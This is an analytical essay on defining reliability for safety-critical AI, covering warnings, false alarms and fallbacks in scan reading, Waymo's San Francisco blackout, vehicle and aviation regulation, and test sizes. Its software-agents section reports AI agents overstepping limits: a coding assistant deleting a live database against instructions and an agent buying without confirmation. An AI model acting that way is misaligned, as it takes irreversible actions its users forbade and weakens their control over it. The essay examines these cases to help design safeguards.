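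An earlier alert usually means more false alarms. At 263 metres, a dark patch on the road might be a stalled truck or a shadow, and the software has to decide whether to alert the driver before the cameras can get a clearer view. False alarms may also slow the driver's response to real ones. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms added about 1.3 seconds to the response to a true alarm, which at 70 miles an hour is another 40 metres. Drivers may not behave like students watching a gauge, but the example shows that even a short delay can matter at that speed.

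Drivers who have stopped watching the road need the longest notice, and being able to stop watching is a large part of a self-driving car's appeal. An alert that comes just before impact, as in the Tesla crashes, is of little use even to an attentive driver.

### When many systems ask for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and made the congestion worse.

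Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later. Over the whole period it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest needed someone to move it.

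The filing counts more than 1,500 stops, about two per car, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders.

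Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months later, reported about 70 remote helpers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer requests from the cars but don't watch them continuously. This can work well if cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them send requests at once. Identical flight computers that run the same faulty program can also all fail at once.

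A small increase in requests can have a large effect. Suppose helpers can answer 45 requests a minute from the 829 cars. If each car needs an answer after every 20 minutes of driving, about 41 requests arrive each minute and waits are short. If each needs one after every ten minutes, the helpers would have to answer 83 requests a minute to keep up. At 45 a minute, each car gets an answer only every 18 minutes, so it drives for ten minutes and waits for eight. Nearly half of the cars are then standing still at any moment, even though they are all requesting help as their designers intended.

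Stopped cars can also block each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote helpers deal with each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the software determined how often the cars sent requests for help, and Waymo has since changed both its software and its operations. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic signals. A sudden rise in requests also now alerts its staff.

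Many of the requests were probably false alarms, since Waymo says its cars can confidently recognise inactive signals in most situations. The company also notes that no one can be certain the remote help was necessary without expert review of each stop. That review would be worth doing, because cutting requests is safe only if the cars still request help at the intersections they can't handle.

Flooding, like a power cut, can affect many cars at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city in November 2026 after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Delays in remote help may have played no part in that case.

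### Do warnings shift the work and the blame to users?

A developer can easily make a system warn more often, but every warning takes users' time and attention. Sometimes the burden falls on people who never chose to use the system. After the San Francisco power cut, the head of the city's emergency department complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance" for the robotaxis.

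Warnings can also shift blame onto the people who receive them. If a reviewer checks ten false alarms and then dismisses a flag that turns out to be right, they will look careless in hindsight because the log shows a warning. Someone who misses a failure because the system didn't flag it can be blamed too. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe operators' apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes. Yet a developer who knows how often the warnings are false can predict that tired reviewers will miss some of the real ones, and is better placed than the reviewers to do something about it.

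This is a good argument against poor warnings, but not against warnings in general. Without any warnings, all 100 errors in the base-rate example would go unnoticed. Designing warnings around how people actually behave is more useful than removing them.

One way is to set a better threshold. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 0.1% of correct outputs but catches only 80% of errors. It raises 180 flags instead of 1,098, and 44% of those 180 are right. With a perfectly attentive reviewer, this setting is worse, because 20 errors escape instead of one. But if 1,098 flags led the reviewer to skip half of them, about 50 errors would escape under the original setting, and the stricter one would be safer. Developers therefore need to test a threshold with the people who will respond to the warnings, not just with the detector.

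Graded warnings avoid some of this trade-off. The system could mark those 180 flags as urgent, for reviewers to handle at once, and the other 918 as routine, to check when they had time. But only 19 of the routine flags (2%) would point to real errors, so reviewers might soon stop checking them. The puzzle experiment offers some support for a middle grade, since people seldom gave up a right answer for wrong advice marked as medium confidence. But only five of the 20 puzzles carried that label.

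When a person has no time to respond, the system needs an automatic fallback. Once Waymo had suspended its service, it directed its cars to pull over and park. A car that pulled over and parked by itself after waiting a minute for an answer would make its passenger late, but would be less likely to block an ambulance. It would also depend less on the remote helper being right. According to US Senator Markey's office, every company he questioned claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote helpers, but a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car has cast doubt on this.

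Parking is a good fallback only if the car can find a safe place and reach it, which may be impossible in a traffic jam. A car that cannot handle unlit traffic lights can probably still detect the kerb, but a car with blinded cameras may not, so it needs another sensor to guide it off the road.

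## Which definition fits safety-critical use?

The continuity definition suits safety-critical use best, but only if the requirement behind it covers errors, warnings and how often the system may decline to decide. It then serves the same purpose as the failure-aware definition and gives engineers something to test. How strict the warning requirement should be depends on what people can still do after a warning.

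### The definitions at their extremes

Suppose two programs each handle 10,000 drug doses a day for a group of hospitals. Program X sets 9,999 of them correctly and gives one patient a lethal dose without warning. Program Y sets 9,900 correctly. In the other 100 cases it withholds the dose and calls a nurse, who works it out by hand. By the correctness definition, X is more reliable, at 99.99% against 99%, even though it kills a patient every day.

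A defender of that definition could sensibly weight errors by the harm they do, so that one lethal dose outweighs thousands of trivial mistakes. But to rank Y properly, the weights must also treat a case as less harmful when it comes with a timely warning, and the definition then includes warnings.

Warnings alone are no better as a standard. A program that calls a nurse for all 10,000 patients would meet that standard, because it has no silent failures, but it would never set a dose.

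Under the continuity definition, whether Y's calls to a nurse count as failures depends on the requirement, as it does for handovers by self-driving cars. But the program that always calls a nurse would also meet a requirement to set the right dose or call a nurse. The requirement therefore has to define when a call is justified, or at least limit the number of calls.

A requirement can also leave out the danger altogether, so software can meet its specification and still bring down an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements, and that the mistakes were in the requirements. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Its designers had not dealt with the likelihood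 and hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

Measured reliability also depends on which failures are logged. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines failure as any deviation from expected performance, which is broad enough to include wrong answers. But it demonstrates its method on system status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Status pages mostly record outages and slow service, so a chatbot could stay online and give confident wrong answers all day without the page recording a failure.

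### What decides the weight of warnings

A warning is valuable if it helps turn a dangerous failure into a safe one. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a faulty train halts instead of crashing. For this to work, the system must detect the error, the warning must arrive before the harm, and the fallback must be free to respond and handle the case correctly.

If each of those steps works 90% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, warnings prevent 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%, of the harm. Raising detection to 99% increases the total only to 72%, and if there is no fallback, even perfect detection prevents no harm.

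The value of warnings also depends on how many errors a person would catch without them. Suppose a system makes 100 harmful errors and a reviewer who checks every output catches 80. Warnings that work 66% of the time would then prevent harm from about 13 of the remaining 20, if they work equally well on those errors. Without the reviewer, the same warnings would prevent harm from 66. Warnings therefore deserve the most weight when a system acts alone but a safe fallback is still possible before its output takes effect.

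| | Fallback | Time to respond | What limits the fallback | Human review of unflagged outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan reader with referral | Radiologist | Hours or days | Staff time | None |
| Driverless car | Safe stop | Seconds | Finding a safe place | None |
| Flight control | Backup computer or pilot | Seconds or less | A flaw shared with the main system | None |
| Software agent | Approval by a person, or undoing the action | As long as the action can wait | Reviewers' attention | Varies |

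### Scan reading with referral

Warnings work well in scan reading because a trained person can take over and the patient can usually wait. The Dutch breast screening test supports this, but it used old examinations, so it can't show how well radiologists would read if they saw only the doubtful scans day after day.

A hospital should also treat the two kinds of wrong verdict differently. If the program wrongly reports a tumour, the patient has further tests, which will usually expose the mistake. If it wrongly reports a healthy scan, the patient goes home and nobody looks again until the next screening or the first symptoms. In practice, then, only the program's healthy verdicts are acted on without review. Reader B's diagnostic coverage is 80% whether its 10 unflagged errors in 1,000 scans are healthy people called back or missed tumours.

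Mishra and colleagues name inadequate training data as one reason such systems miss serious conditions. A program is also unlikely to flag a condition it was never trained to detect. A hospital can look for these misses by having radiologists reread a random sample of unflagged scans. At B's usual rate, rereading 300 unflagged scans would turn up about three silent errors, and a sudden rise would show that something had changed.

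Hospitals will probably have to write such terms into their own contracts for now, since the EU's AI Act is vague about warnings.

### Automated driving

Road rules already put more weight on warnings as the driver does less. UN Regulation 171 (EUR-Lex) covers driver assistance systems, which help with steering and speed but never replace the driver. The driver remains responsible throughout, and so is supposed to notice whatever the system misses.

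*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive the car themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system must continuously check for failures and for how far its sensors can still detect. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", and any film or game on the car's own screens must stop. If the driver doesn't respond by taking over, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, a procedure for reducing danger that can end in a stop.

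Under that regulation, a justified request for help is part of performing as required, whereas the California disengagement figures count it as a failure.

The requirements increase further when there is no driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to diagnose its own faults, assess whether it can still do the whole driving task, and recognise when rain, fog or changes in light take it outside its permitted conditions. It must signal major failures immediately. If it can't go on, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

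At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 96 metres and seven seconds to stop. If its cameras have just failed, it has to cover those 96 metres using its other sensors or its last picture of the road. A car in an automated car park, where the EU limit is 30 km/h, stops within nine metres. The same warning is worth more in the car park because the fallback is much easier to carry out.

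The EU rules leave a gap in what a vehicle must signal. The European Commission defines a failure as a component or system ceasing to behave as intended because of a fault. If a vehicle overlooks a pedestrian while its sensors are working, that comes under a separate heading, operational safety. The duty to signal major failures therefore covers a broken camera more clearly than a confident misreading. This is partly unavoidable because no system can signal a mistake it hasn't detected, so regulators have to limit such mistakes by other means, such as tests.

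The EU has also begun to address false alarms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), on automated valet parking, lets a car continue without a safety stop if it only appeared to leave its permitted area, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside.

New UN rules will extend this approach to many more countries. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the UN adopted them on 24 June and they should take effect in January 2027. One version is a global technical regulation, which countries must write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet final. A United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) gives the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of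 them do.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft global regulation calls for a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than a single performance score. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, adds that the rules separate features that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. When a feature needs such a person, the system must check that they are ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, it must bring the car to a controlled state called a mitigated risk condition.

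Reaching that condition is not always safe. In April 2026, while the UN was still settling the text, the engineering association SAE proposed a change to the reporting rules. SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occurred on the way. Under that wording, a robotaxi that stopped in front of a fire engine could count as a successful fallback. After the San Francisco power cut, regulators have good reason to want those stops reported.

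### Flight control

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a warning has to lead to a fallback that can keep it flying. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the lifetime of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this limit at roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, since all the aircraft of one type may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

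Suppose an AI flight controller fails λ times an hour, a monitor misses a share m of those failures, and the backup has a chance q of failing before the aircraft lands. If m and q are small, the risk of losing control is about

λ × (m + q) per hour

If the controller fails once in 1,000 hours, m and q together must not exceed one in a million, but if it fails only once in 100,000 hours, they can add up to one in 10,000. A controller that fails less often can use a weaker monitor, so correctness and warning are partly interchangeable. But the self-checks of today's language models and image readers miss far more than one failure in 10,000, so the monitor would have to be something other than the AI's self-checks.

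Bloomfield and Rushby explain that civil aviation also requires that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however rare the fault. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific aircraft. A supplier could not get flight-control AI certified as "reliable" in general, because the effect of its failures depends on the monitor, backup and pilots around it.

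For the aircraft as a whole, then, continuity has to come first, and warnings matter mainly because they help maintain it by triggering the switch to a backup.

### Software agents and irreversible actions

Software agents can do harm before anyone has time to read a warning. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Even an accurate confidence score would have come too late to prevent either action if the agent had reported it afterward.

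A low confidence figure beforehand would have been useful, but an agent that ignores an instruction may still report high confidence. It is safer to set limits by type of action. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent written operating procedures, like those for a junior employee, that list forbidden actions, conditions for stopping, and actions that need a person's approval. They would restrict its access "as if it were an untrusted service account", meaning a login for a program that isn't trusted. Separate software that the agent can't override then enforces the rules.

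Such a gate catches every listed action, including the ones the agent is sure about, but it produces many false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a week, and 100 of them are irreversible, including two that would do serious harm. A person reviews all 100. That is only 1% of the agent's work, but 98 of the checks are unnecessary, and a busy reviewer may soon approve everything without reading it.

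Companies can ease this problem by making actions reversible. If a company keeps deleted databases recoverable for 30 days and holds payments for an hour, a warning that comes after the AI acts can still be in time. Reviewers could then concentrate on the few actions that nobody can delay or undo, such as an email to a customer who needs an answer now.

Completion rates can also hide unauthorised actions when agents delegate work to other agents. Pan and colleagues report that, in some hierarchies, longer chains of delegation led to more of these actions even as the agents completed more tasks. A company that tracked only completed tasks would think the longer chains were an improvement.

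### A sample requirement

A usable requirement for a scan reader with referral could look like this. The figures are only illustrative.

| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Silent errors | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the scans the system decides itself |
| False alarms | The system refers at most 5% of the scans it would have read correctly |
| Answered share | The system decides at least 90% of all scans |
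| Time to warn of a doubtful scan | The scan reaches a radiologist within ten minutes, and before any result goes to the patient |
| Time to warn of inoperability | An alarm sounds within one minute |
| Fallback | Radiologists read every scan until the system works again |

The limits have to be compatible with each other. A reader whose verdicts would be right on 95% of scans would misread 500 in 10,000, and it has to refer more than 99.8% of those to keep silent errors under the limit. The false-alarm limit also lets it refer up to 475 of the 9,500 scans it would read correctly. If it refers that many, it decides about 9,025 scans, just above the required 90%.

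None of the scan readers from the earlier examples comes close to meeting the requirement. B makes 10 silent errors in the 900 scans it decides, which is over 100 times the limit, and its false alarm rate of 6.3% is also too high. C, the most accurate, has a silent error rate 200 times the limit. If no product meets the requirement, a hospital could openly relax it or keep having radiologists read every scan.

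It is useful to limit both false alarms and the answered share, even though a reader that decides 90% of scans can't raise many false alarms, because the false alarm rate can help explain a drop in the answered share. Suppose the answered share drops to 70% after the hospital buys a new scanner. A steady false alarm rate would suggest that the reader can't handle the new images, while a higher one would suggest that it is referring too many scans it would have read correctly. The hospital can only tell the difference if the system records the verdict it would have given on each scan it refers.

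### How much testing would prove it?

The silent-error limit is by far the hardest to verify. If the true rate of silent errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a rate that high must have no more than a 5% chance of producing a clean test:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So the test needs about 30,000 scans that the system decides itself, without a single silent error. If the answered share is 90%, the hospital would have to run about 33,300 scans to get that many. A good estimate of false alarms and the answered share takes only a few thousand scans.

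One silent error doesn't make proof impossible, but it does make it more expensive.

| Silent errors found | Cases needed for the same claim |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical", which seems too strong at this level. But the evaluators have to fix the size of the test in advance, or they could keep adding cases until the result looked good. If the developers change the program after an error, the count of tests starts again from zero.

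A system that only just meets the limit, with a true silent-error rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a silent error. With a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need a rate about ten times lower than the limit to have a reasonable chance of proving that their system meets it.

The cases also have to be representative. Bloomfield and Rushby say this requires a random selection from the conditions of actual use, an accurate way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and grounds for expecting the future to resemble the past. In screening, the correct answer may not be known until a later examination. Several scans from one patient provide less evidence than the same number from different patients, because the system may misread all of that one patient's scans for the same reason.

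By this measure, even a large study can be too small. In the Dutch test, the program alone would have decided very roughly 38% of 41,469 mammograms, or about 15,800. Even if all of those decisions had been right, the result would support only a silent-error rate below about 1 in 5,300, not one below 1 in 10,000.

The choice of denominator can greatly change how large a test must be. Suppose a hospital wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients with cancer to be wrongly told they are healthy. To test this, it needs 30,000 patients who have cancer. If one in 200 people screened has it, the hospital must screen six million people.

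For flight control, the same formula gives three billion hours of running without failure, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid this by combining tests with a detailed understanding of the system. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident, from studying the design, that a system has no faults. After a given period without failures, they can expect about ten times that period without failures. Aircraft makers can also begin with a few aircraft, for which a smaller claim is enough, and use each year's experience to support the claim for the next.

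That shortcut is largely unavailable for current AI. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they prefer to rely on guards. A developer who has only test results can claim little more than the number of cases supports. Retesting after significant changes, as Pan and colleagues recommend, adds to the work. Reusing the same 30,000 scans each time would take less work, but the developers could gradually tune the program to those scans.

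### One word or several?

The best reason to define "reliability" broadly, as Rabanser and colleagues do, is that buyers and managers ask whether a system is reliable but seldom ask about its diagnostic coverage. If the answer covers only correct outputs or uninterrupted service, nobody may think to ask about warnings until after an accident.

The case against a broad definition of reliability is that it encourages people to use a combined score, which can hide a serious weakness. Under their formula, an agent that scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for robustness and 0.50 for predictability gets an overall 0.80, the same as an agent that scores 0.80 on all three. A company that planned to leave its agent unattended should strongly prefer the second agent.

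Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument in the case of safety. They keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their separate safety score can have the same problem. They calculate it by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that does the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that does minor harm in 4%.

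Silent errors are also rare and can have severe consequences, so warnings should be kept out of the average for the same reason as safety. A hospital or transport company should call a system reliable for a particular use only if it meets every limit in the requirement.

Using the broad word this way does little harm, and measurements still use separate terms. Aviation has used separate terms for decades without neglecting warnings, because its requirements set numerical limits for them.
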